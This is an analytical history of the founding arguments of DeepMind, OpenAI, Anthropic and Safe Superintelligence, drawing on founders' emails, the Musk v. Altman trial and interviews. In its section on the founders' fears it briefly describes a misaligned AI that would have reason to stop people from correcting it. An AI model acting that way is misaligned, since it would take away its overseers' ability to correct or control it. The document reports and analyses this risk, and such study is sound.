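# Building advanced AI to make it safe: the founding arguments of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and later labs

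## The argument that worried people should build advanced AI themselves

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence set out to build artificial intelligence (AI) at least as capable as people. Leading founders at all four also said that such AI could be catastrophic. They went ahead because they expected somebody to build it anyway, and thought the world would be safer if careful people were among the builders. The labs' founding rationales, meaning the reasons their founders gave publicly or privately for building it themselves, differ in detail, partly because each lab after DeepMind was reacting to an earlier one.

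| Lab | Founded | Main founders | Where they came from | Reacting to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | September 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Hassabis and Legg: academic research in London; Suleyman: conflict-resolution consulting | No existing lab |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Altman: Y Combinator; Musk: Tesla and SpaceX; Brockman: Stripe; Sutskever: Google | Google, DeepMind's owner since 2014 |
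| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Sutskever and Levy: OpenAI; Gross: formerly Apple | OpenAI |

The rival labs share people and money as well as an argument. Musk, who helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, had been an early investor in DeepMind, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, then left OpenAI in May 2024 after what Firstpost's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever launches new firm* (2024) describes as a significant disagreement with its leaders over AI safety. Hassabis, who still runs DeepMind, was reportedly an early investor in Anthropic, and Semafor adds that Dario Amodei considers him a role model.

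### What the founders feared

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence because they predict that machines will keep developing after they reach the human level (Fortune, 2024). The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, or the labs that make them. An incumbent is a lab already in the race, and an entrant is a new lab that joins it.

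The fear takes two main forms, misalignment and misuse. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large mathematical model until its outputs score well on examples and tests, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A system can score well without having the goals its developers wanted, in which case it is misaligned. People tend to catch the resulting mistakes in a weak system but may miss them in a very capable one. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates this with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. A system pursuing the wrong goal would also have a reason to stop people from correcting it, since correction would interfere with that goal. Anthropic adds that even if nobody can solve this problem, the world might look safe until very powerful systems arrive.

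Misuse is harm that people do with AI that works as they intend, and OpenAI's founders worried most about one person or company gaining too much power. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", in a message reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Competition makes both dangers worse, because a company or government that fears losing a race may use a system before having good reason to trust it.

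Many informed people disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called the danger "farfetched" in remarks that a reporter relayed to Musk's office in 2016. Anthropic granted in 2023 that its whole picture might be wrongheaded. But the founders' argument could start from only a modest chance of catastrophe.

### The six premises

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Musk a short email. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Much of the founding rationale is already there, but a good deal is missing. Written out in full, the argument takes six premises:

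1. Advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. Others will build it anyway.
3. Who builds it changes the outcome.
4. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
5. Only a lab at or near the frontier can put that care to use.
6. We will stay careful under pressure, and our entry will not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

The conclusion is that worried people who can start a lab should do so. Two of the premises recur so often in the debate that they need names. The inevitability premise is that others will build advanced AI anyway, and the better-actor premise is that the speaker's lab would be more careful.

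Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are about the world, so an outsider can argue about them using evidence on technology, economics and history, without knowing the founder's character. But half of the better-actor premise compares the founder with a rival, and the founder is hardly a neutral judge. Premise 6 combines a promise (we will stay careful) with a forecast (our rivals will not speed up much because of us). A founder can try to back the promise with a binding structure, meaning a board, charter, legal form or published policy meant to hold the lab to its purpose under financial or competitive pressure. Such a structure can't back the forecast, because that depends on what other companies do.

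Premise 1 gives the reason for the founders' worry. If it is false, that worry is unfounded, and Anthropic acknowledges that the stakes of anything it does are much lower in its optimistic scenario. The other five premises lead from the worry to the conclusion that worried people should build advanced AI themselves, and the conclusion depends on all five.

One premise of the argument is that someone will build advanced AI even if worried people don't. If nobody else would, a worried founder creates the very danger the lab exists to reduce. The premise must also be that others would build it about as soon without the lab, because a new lab could still speed up something that would have happened eventually. Testing this would require knowing what would have happened without the lab, which nobody can observe.

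Premise 3 holds only if care can reduce the danger. If no one knows how to control a superintelligence and no one can find out in time, a careful builder produces the same disaster as a careless one. Brockman made this point to Musk in January 2018, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Anthropic's plan changes in its pessimistic scenario, where safety is essentially unsolvable. The company says that its role would then be to gather evidence of the danger and sound the alarm, and that very advanced AI should not be built.

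If a worried founder would be no better than the people already leading the field, they merely replace one risky leader with another. Being worried about AI does not settle whether someone can be trusted with it, and OpenAI's founders argued about this among themselves. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship, and that it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator himself.

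The argument needs Premise 5 to justify founding a company, because careful people would have no need to enter the race if they could do as much good in a university, with small models, or by advising governments. Anthropic answers that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near the human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, though it concedes that things could have been otherwise. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since moved to Tesla, made a harsher point in 2018 when he told Musk that a lab that cannot seriously compete but publishes its research openly may make things worse, because Google can copy every advance for free.

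That leaves premise 6. A lab that becomes less careful under pressure is just another competitor, and a lab that stays careful can still do damage if its arrival frightens others into hurrying. Anthropic acknowledges the second danger and says it must make every effort to avoid it. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objects that founders, funders and employees will all "face enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that the essay doesn't discuss how Anthropic's actions will affect other labs. The objection is fair. Anthropic says its concerns shape its governance and hiring, and it promised commitments that outsiders could check, but listing safeguards doesn't show that they will hold. Formal models of races can help calculate how much extra speed would cancel out a given amount of extra care.

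Some of the premises are also in tension with each other. Working at the frontier is expensive, so the more firmly a founder believes premise 5, the more commercial pressure there is on the promise in premise 6. Premise 3 also makes premise 6 harder to defend. If the race is already so crowded that one more lab will barely change its speed, it is harder to explain why one more lab would change its outcome. The argument can still hold, but the founder needs to explain specifically how a single new lab would improve safety without speeding up the race.

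An argument that needs this many premises is weaker than it seems. If premises 2 to 6 each have an 80% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. These figures are only illustrative, because the premises are not independent and most of them can be partly true. If any of these premises is false, fear of AI does not justify founding the lab, though the founders may have had other good reasons, such as curing diseases.

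### Evidence about the founders' motives

Founders' launch statements are the easiest evidence to find and need the most discounting. In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) told the public that the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Three days before the launch, Musk had reminded Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He had also insisted on a headline commitment of $1 billion so that the lab would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The statement may still have been sincere, but the founders chose their words for the researchers they hoped to hire.

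The wording of OpenAI's launch statement is uncertain because versions differ on whether it included the word "safely", which matters for judging how large a part safety played. In the version now on OpenAI's website, the founders hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) posted a copy of the press release on launch day that reads "as is possible safely", and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's site a day later.

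Private emails are better evidence, especially where the writers admit something against their own interest. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. But private emails are also written for particular readers. Altman's email of May 2015 went to Musk, a rich man whose backing he wanted. These emails became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog, so interested parties chose much of what was released. One page that OpenAI published during the dispute quotes Musk in November 2015 saying that the nonprofit structure "doesn't seem optimal", but an ellipsis replaces his next sentence, in which he complained specifically about paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock.

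Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission, and he and Altman both testified under oath when the case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's story to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Altman's testimony centred on Musk's wish for control. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's account that, when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control after Musk's death, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

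Perjury law and cross-examination discourage outright invention, but both men were describing events from years earlier, with up to $150 billion in damages at stake. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge agreed, so the court never decided between their accounts or settled who had betrayed the mission.

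In a private journal entry from 2017 that came up at the trial, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time he testified, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports his explanation that he was weighing whether to accept Musk's terms or part ways, at a point when the founders already believed the mission needed a for-profit company. A private journal is some of the best evidence of motive a historian can get, but this entry can be read either as a sign that Brockman wanted personal wealth or as part of his thinking about that decision.

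Interviews given years later have the opposite weakness, because the speakers know how things turned out. Legg told TIME that he used to raise AGI and its risks with potential recruits to see how they reacted, which fits his published views from the period. Sebastian Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Those conversations give a detailed picture of how Hassabis sees himself, but they are weaker evidence of what he was thinking in 2010.

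All these sources show safety mixed with other motives. *Book review*, on Mallaby's history, describes Hassabis as torn between being a pure scientist, who values knowledge for its own sake, and the pivotal figure in humanity's encounter with a new intelligence. Another reviewer, millicosm, in *Book Review*, summarises his early hopes for AGI as infinite knowledge, power and money, and an end to poverty. In a January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and listed more safety work as a way to keep it. He also wrote that the lab would not destroy the world to win a race, and he may well have meant both. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was franker than any of the founders. Asked why he continued his research when he expected governments to use it to terrorize people, he said that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the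 prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Anyone who believes that AI will transform the world has a reason to fear it, but the same belief makes it the most exciting and probably the most lucrative thing to work on. People who felt only the fear had little reason to start a company. It is therefore unsurprising that those who say they are most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it and enjoy its riches, though a New York Times history reprinted by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) calls this a paradox.

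Mixed motives bear directly on the premise that the founder would be a better actor than others and on the promise to stay careful, because both depend partly on the founder's character. Sutskever and Brockman recognised this in 2017, when they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Mixed motives do not affect the premises about the world. Whether others would build AGI anyway, for example, does not depend on whether Brockman wanted a billion dollars.

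## DeepMind: one careful project ahead of everyone else

DeepMind's founders had no careless rival to point to in 2010, because hardly anyone was seriously trying to build AGI. They hoped to turn that into an advantage. Their single-project plan was for one careful team to get so far ahead that it would have time to make AGI safe before anyone caught up. It ran roughly like this:

1. Gather the best researchers in one team, early.
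2. Get close to AGI with a long lead.
3. Stop making the system more capable, and spend the lead working out how it behaves and how to control it.
4. Release it only then.

The evidence for these steps comes from different years. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) describes Hassabis imagining elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence. His models were the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the hidden space station of the science-fiction hero Ender Wiggin.

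Hassabis described the pause himself in March 2022, when the presenter of DeepMind's podcast asked whether the company had a responsibility to stop at some point. "Potentially," he answered (*DeepMind*, 2022). He said that as AGI came near, it might be best to "pause the pushing of the performance of these systems", study them in minute detail and perhaps prove their limits mathematically. He wanted the world's best minds to join in, "Avengers assembled", and had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao.

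In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said he would have liked to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but the world would have had some of the benefits before then. Along the way, the researchers would have split off specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

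All three accounts date from long after 2010, and Hassabis may remember a neater plan than the one he had.

### Where the plan came from

The record from the founding years shows Shane Legg's fears much more clearly than Hassabis's. On 31 October 2009, Legg lectured on machine superintelligence to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) records the argument of his final slide. Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would be extremely fast, and researchers would understand both a powerful family of neural networks and how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be building brain-like AGI, and the promising groups would get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than desktops. But nobody would have a practical theory of how to make the resulting AGI safe.

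In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was already running, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance that badly made AI would lead to human extinction within about a year of that point at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as the number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Legg worked on building a technology he feared in part because he thought that purely abstract work on making it safe would be very shaky. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work. He called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". It is a good argument for doing safety research alongside AGI research, but a weaker one for leading the field, since people can study a design without building the most capable version of it. This approach also leaves much of the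 safety work until late, when a lab with a rival close behind would find it hardest to stop.

Before DeepMind existed, Legg wrote a blog post criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about superintelligence, for seeming to think that only one centrally coordinated effort could be safe. Relying on a single project, he wrote, "spells almost certain failure". He preferred a parent organisation that would back several teams, drop the ones that stalled, and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress. Hassabis also planned to concentrate on safety at that stage, but the idea of a single elite team seems to have been his own.

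Hassabis and Legg met at University College London, where Hassabis was doing a doctorate in neuroscience, according to Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*. Legg recalled on the podcast that researchers then would roll their eyes at the mention of AGI and walk away. Both men took the idea seriously, which gave them a good deal in common.

The early record of Hassabis mostly shows scientific ambition. He pitched DeepMind to investors with a two-line business plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He meant the second step to cover the big questions in science and medicine. He told the Stanford audience that if the company had failed, he would have pursued AI at a university or wherever else he could. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference near San Francisco. Hodson's account of the talk covers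 brains and software and does not mention danger.

Hassabis may still have been worried. He says that 10 or 15 years ago he was already very worried about a race, and he has described the same pause in several settings. But the evidence for his fear is mostly retrospective, whereas Legg put his on record at the time. The scientific motive would also have justified founding DeepMind even if AI were harmless, so "solve intelligence" isn't evidence for the safety plan.

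Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the summit because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. DeepMind went on to raise £2 million in initial funding, including £1.4 million from Thiel. DeepMind's plan called for deliberate delay in its final stage, but Thiel had told the previous year's summit that he feared delay more than a robot uprising. His biggest fear was that the Singularity, the explosion of machine intelligence that gave the conference its name, would take too long to come.

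### What had to go right

The plan depended on having few capable rivals, on controlling when the system came out, and on an owner who would accept delay.

The lead DeepMind needed over its rivals depended on how long the safety work would take. If the work takes two years and the nearest rival is one year behind, the careful lab must either release its system before the work is done or let the rival go first. Hassabis guessed that a careful route might have taken ten years longer. He was describing a slower approach throughout, so a pause at the end might have taken less time. Still, unless its rivals slowed down too, DeepMind would probably have needed a lead of years.

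In 2011 it did not seem absurd that one careful project could be ahead of everyone else. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited record of a phone call about AI risk, in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups. He doubted that big internet companies would produce the important insights, "with the possible exception of Google which actually is working on AGI". Dario Amodei, also on the call, said that Google or Facebook might change everyone's view of intelligent systems within a few years.

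But the number of careful groups is weak evidence of how many capable ones there were or soon would be. In his own lecture, Legg had forecast a crowded field by the early 2020s. If he was right, DeepMind had to finish well before then, yet he gave even odds of human-level AI arriving by 2028. He also saw how the field might become crowded. In the 2011 interview, he said that more awareness of the danger could be a double-edged sword, because companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

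DeepMind's lead also depended on what kind of problem AGI turned out to be. A team of exceptional scientists has a large advantage while progress depends on ideas that nobody else has, but a much smaller one when others can buy progress with bigger computers. Hassabis says the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well AI systems could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world. That made chatbots a valuable product that companies could improve with engineering and money. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how far scale alone would go, and it fell behind for a while. After that, it could no longer decide alone when the public would get access to the technology.

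Even a lab with a long lead has to know when to stop. Hassabis said he would look for signs such as a truly original idea or a new scientific theory that held up. One reader of the podcast excerpts asked how he could be sure that such signs would come before AGI, or early enough to leave time for the work. The reader also asked why the world's best mathematicians should wait for them if the problem was so pressing. There was no good answer to that in Hassabis's plan, only the hope that the lead would be long enough.

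### Why DeepMind sold to Google

DeepMind's favourite technique, reinforcement learning, uses a great deal of computing power because a program has to try something, get a score and adjust itself an enormous number of times. DeepMind began with the video game Pong, giving its program only the 20,000 pixels on the screen. As Hassabis remembers it, the program went between two and six months without winning a point before it started to win. Meanwhile, the company's couple of million dollars was running out. Harder problems needed far more practice. Hodson puts AlphaGo's training on the board game Go at thousands of years of human playing time.

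Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Accounts differ on whether Hassabis had to sell. In Mallaby's telling, money had become tight. By late 2012 Thiel would not invest more because he found the field too expensive and too mainstream. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after Mark Zuckerberg failed to see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made an offer. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked fundraising, and Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

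Hodson says that Hassabis didn't need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. The two accounts could both be largely right, since DeepMind may have had enough money to pay its staff but no way to pay for the computers that AGI would take. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, while Hodson, whom Hassabis refused to see, relied mostly on anonymous sources. Mallaby's access is a strong reason to trust his account of why Hassabis sold, though founders may prefer to remember a sale as a necessity.

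Google's computing power improved DeepMind's chances of reaching AGI first, but it also gave a large public company the means to overrule a pause. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone in 2017 and lost £282 million overall. The founders had negotiated safety conditions into the sale, but a lab that loses that much each year is poorly placed to defy the company covering the loss. In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. The move was unrelated to AGI, but it showed that Google could reorganise parts of DeepMind when it wanted to.

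Google deserves some credit. Hodson found in 2019 that it had not interfered much with DeepMind, and it had paid for years of research with little prospect of profit. But Hassabis's plan required a harder kind of patience. Google would have had to hold back a nearly finished AGI, perhaps the most valuable product in history, while competitors worked on theirs.

Depending on Google also made it harder for DeepMind to work in secret. DeepMind kept its standing inside the company partly through publicity, such as AlphaGo's 2016 win over a Go champion, which 280 million people watched. The sale to Google had already given others a reason to compete, since they now feared Google as well as AGI. Musk, who had lost the bidding for DeepMind, attended a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX in August 2015 and helped launch OpenAI that December.

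Staying independent might not have saved the plan. Thiel wanted AGI sooner, and other investors would have wanted their money back. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that independent labs could raise enough money for the computers, but it was hard, and by then DeepMind's successes had made AGI easier to believe in.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis stayed at the frontier after DeepMind lost its long lead. His later position is that safety comes from trusted people taking part in the important decisions. At Stanford he spoke of "building influence" and called DeepMind an important actor but "only one actor in this space".

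This keeps much of the founding argument, including the inevitability and better-actor premises and the need to be at the frontier. But in the single-project plan, care was supposed to lead to safety because DeepMind could decide on its own to wait. Someone who is only one of several decision-makers has to persuade the others to wait, and Hassabis also has to persuade his employer.

His own account of the competition suggests how difficult that is. He called it probably the most ferocious ever, with a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. He said the labs are in a prisoners' dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if everyone took more care, but each gains by taking less. Even a lab run by trustworthy people loses ground if it spends longer than its rivals making its system safe.

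In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an outside body based on the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Labs would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, passing the tests could become a condition of entering the American market. If necessary, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year, and that he said the other major lab leaders agreed at a high level.

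Hassabis has kept up the theme since. In September, he said of Dario Amodei's slowdown proposal that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On 1 December, he backed the British prime minister's views on AI and called regulation and governance very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

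Both the old plan and the new one include the idea of slowing down near AGI. In the July essay, Hassabis wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that progress was outpacing understanding. He had once thought it might be best to pause in a situation close to this one. He did not propose that Google DeepMind pause alone. Any extra time would now have to come from an agreement among rivals, and the only definite period on offer is 30 days, far short of the ten extra years he would have liked.

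This replaces the single-project argument and is more realistic in a crowded field, but it is a weaker reason to found a lab, because a standards body could test models and coordinate a slowdown no matter who ran the companies. Running one of them does get Hassabis a hearing in Washington and among his competitors, which may well matter a lot. But it is easy for companies to agree in general terms, and harder once agreeing means holding back a release.

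Everyone could also see if the old plan failed, because nobody could claim that DeepMind had a long lead once other labs had caught up. It is harder to tell whether a seat at the table has failed, because the case for staying seems stronger the more reckless the others at the table are. To make the view testable, Hassabis would have to say in advance what would persuade him to leave.

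## OpenAI: a nonprofit counterweight to Google

Google had owned DeepMind for sixteen months when Altman emailed Musk in May 2015. DeepMind's founders were counting on a long lead, which Altman and Musk saw as dangerous, at least with Google as the owner. Their remedy was a second lab, a nonprofit that would share its work with the world.

### Altman's email, premise by premise

Altman's email of 25 May is six sentences long and leaves much of its argument implicit. He asks whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, which assumes that AI is dangerous, but he never says so.

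Altman answers that almost certainly nobody could stop AI, which is the inevitability premise, but he gives no reasons. This is also an easier question than whether AI could be delayed. It is hard to see how anyone could stop it for good, but a delay of ten years might be possible, and safety researchers could use the time. Altman presumably thought governments could do something, since he promised that his project would "aggressively support all regulation".

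He then argued that someone other than Google should build AI first. He didn't explain what was wrong with Google or claim any special skill at making AI safe. His project differed in its ownership, since a nonprofit would hold the technology so that it "belongs to the world". The better-actor premise therefore rested on a legal form, which outsiders can inspect more easily than a founder's character but which founders can change.

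The word "first" implies that care is only useful at the frontier. Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, which was also one of the models Hassabis had in mind. Altman thought Y Combinator could get many of the top fifty or so people to work on it, with startup-like rewards if it succeeded.

Altman didn't discuss how Google might react. On launch day in December, he told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The labs were competing for staff, not racing to release dangerous systems, but OpenAI had provoked its rival before doing any research.

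On 24 June Altman proposed that the mission be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to The Tech Emails Files, an online index of court exhibits. He said this distributed version of the future seemed the safest, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't clear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, and whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the board. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

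For an early sketch, this is a serious attempt to keep the promise to stay careful. It separates the people with the most reason to hurry from the people who decide what to do with the results. But it gives those decisions to a board of five technology magnates, which is an odd way to distribute power.

The plan had changed by 20 November, according to an email that OpenAI later published. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would mention the rule. In his reply, Musk objected to other parts of the structure but not to this rule.

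The rule was a real check, but it had two weaknesses. It covered only release, so researchers could build a dangerous system without asking anyone, and it would do little to stop a misaligned system from causing harm in the lab. It also gave Sutskever, whom OpenAI announced as its research director three weeks later, a say in whether his own team's work was safe to release.

### Why a second lab?

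Musk explained his hostility to Google at the trial in April 2026. He testified that his worries took shape in a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, who predicted that AI would bring utopia (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist". Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on "An open-source non-profit."

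This account of a private conversation comes only from Musk, who gave it eleven years later while suing OpenAI and running a competitor. He also told the jury that he came up with the idea for OpenAI. But in the May 2015 email exchange, Altman proposes the lab and Musk answers, "Probably worth a conversation." The two may have discussed it before, though Altman's email reads like a new suggestion.

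The emails do support Musk's claim that he was afraid of Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he complained that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

OpenAI's founders worried much more than DeepMind's had about who would control AGI. They saw a danger in the long lead that the single-project plan relied on for safety. An AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still be a disaster if the owner wanted to rule the world, or didn't mind if humanity died out. Even if the technical problem were solved, somebody would still have to stop one company from having the only AGI.

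In March 2016, after a *Wired* fact-checker sent him questions, Brockman described how a second lab might help. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check." This balance-of-power argument holds only if defence is about as easy as attack. If one person with a capable AI can design a plague faster than a thousand others can develop vaccines, spreading the capability makes things worse. Having more labs also does little about misalignment, since every additional lab that builds AGI could misalign it.

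The balance-of-power argument also fits badly with Altman's stated mission of creating the first general AI, because the lab that did so would, for a while, have the only one. The world would then depend on OpenAI's willingness to give its advantage away, much as it would have depended on DeepMind's willingness to pause. The founders answered that a nonprofit would have less reason to keep the advantage for itself.

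### What the founders told the public

OpenAI's launch statement of 11 December 2015 contains much of this argument but doesn't name Google or DeepMind as a danger. Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to make the conversation about humanity winning rather than any one company. Three hours after the announcement, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well".

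The wording softened between the drafts and the published text. On 8 December, Musk and Altman both wrote opening paragraphs warning against the concentration of AI's power. In the published text, this warning became a hope that AI would be broadly and evenly distributed, which is more pleasant to read but obscures the claim that a particular company was likely to concentrate that power.

The founders were also vaguer in public than in private about what they meant to build. Altman's private mission was to create the first general AI. In its launch statement, OpenAI wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and that it hoped to be a leading research institution by then. A reader could easily have taken OpenAI for a generous research institute rather than an attempt to reach AGI before Google.

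The announcement also left out the board's veto over dangerous releases. Instead, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It acknowledged that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both misalignment and misuse. But it offered openness and freedom from financial obligations as the reasons to trust it, and the founders privately regarded the openness as temporary.

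### The dispute over openness

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents emailed Musk to object that publishing AI research was not a panacea and might increase the risk to the world. The sender also pointed him to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

Sutskever summarised the worry fairly. AI might at some point improve very suddenly, which researchers call a hard takeoff, and safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. If both are true, a lab that publishes everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to use its difficult research, skip the precautions and build unsafe AI.

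He didn't try to refute this, and wrote that as researchers got nearer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the lab's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

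This policy is quite sensible, because early systems were weak and publishing let outsiders check the work. But the lab would have to recognise in time that its research had become dangerous, and it couldn't take back what it had already published. A careless rival could start from those papers and do only the remaining work itself.

The exchange does more to weaken OpenAI's claim to be a better actor than Google. Openness was one of the two things that made OpenAI Google's opposite. Three weeks after the launch, the research director told his co-founders that this openness would end as AGI approached, when it would matter most who had the technology. The public would then have to rely on the nonprofit and the founders' judgement.

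Brockman made part of this caveat public in his March 2016 answers for *Wired*. He said that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though OpenAI would still give away the benefits of its research. He didn't mention recruitment there.

### 2017: hardware changes the argument

In February 2016 Sutskever still thought that building AGI depended mainly on ideas. He told Musk that top people produced powerful ideas and that large computer clusters helped but "play a less important role". If he was right, a nonprofit with excellent researchers could compete with Google.

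Sixteen months later, Sutskever had changed his mind. In an update of 12 June 2017, which OpenAI published along with his later memo, he explained that a big cluster used to let a lab run many experiments at once but could not make a single large experiment much faster. The advantage was modest enough that a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, so they could run one a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he wrote that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

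In his memo of 12 July, "The business of building AGI", he argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. He compared this to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

To be in the business of building *safe* AGI, he wrote, OpenAI needed four things:

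- the best AI results each year;
- 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, as soon as possible;
- growth from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020;
- an "overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a new chip.

The larger cluster would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Sutskever estimated that even then, OpenAI would have about a twentieth as many graphics chips as Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams. Spending would have to grow exponentially each year, though he thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. The founders had publicly pledged $1 billion in 2015 and had expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

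Sutskever's timetable was far too fast; he expected robotics to be completely solved within three years. But he was right that computing power would decide who could compete. This wasn't obvious, as DeepMind later underestimated how much scale mattered.

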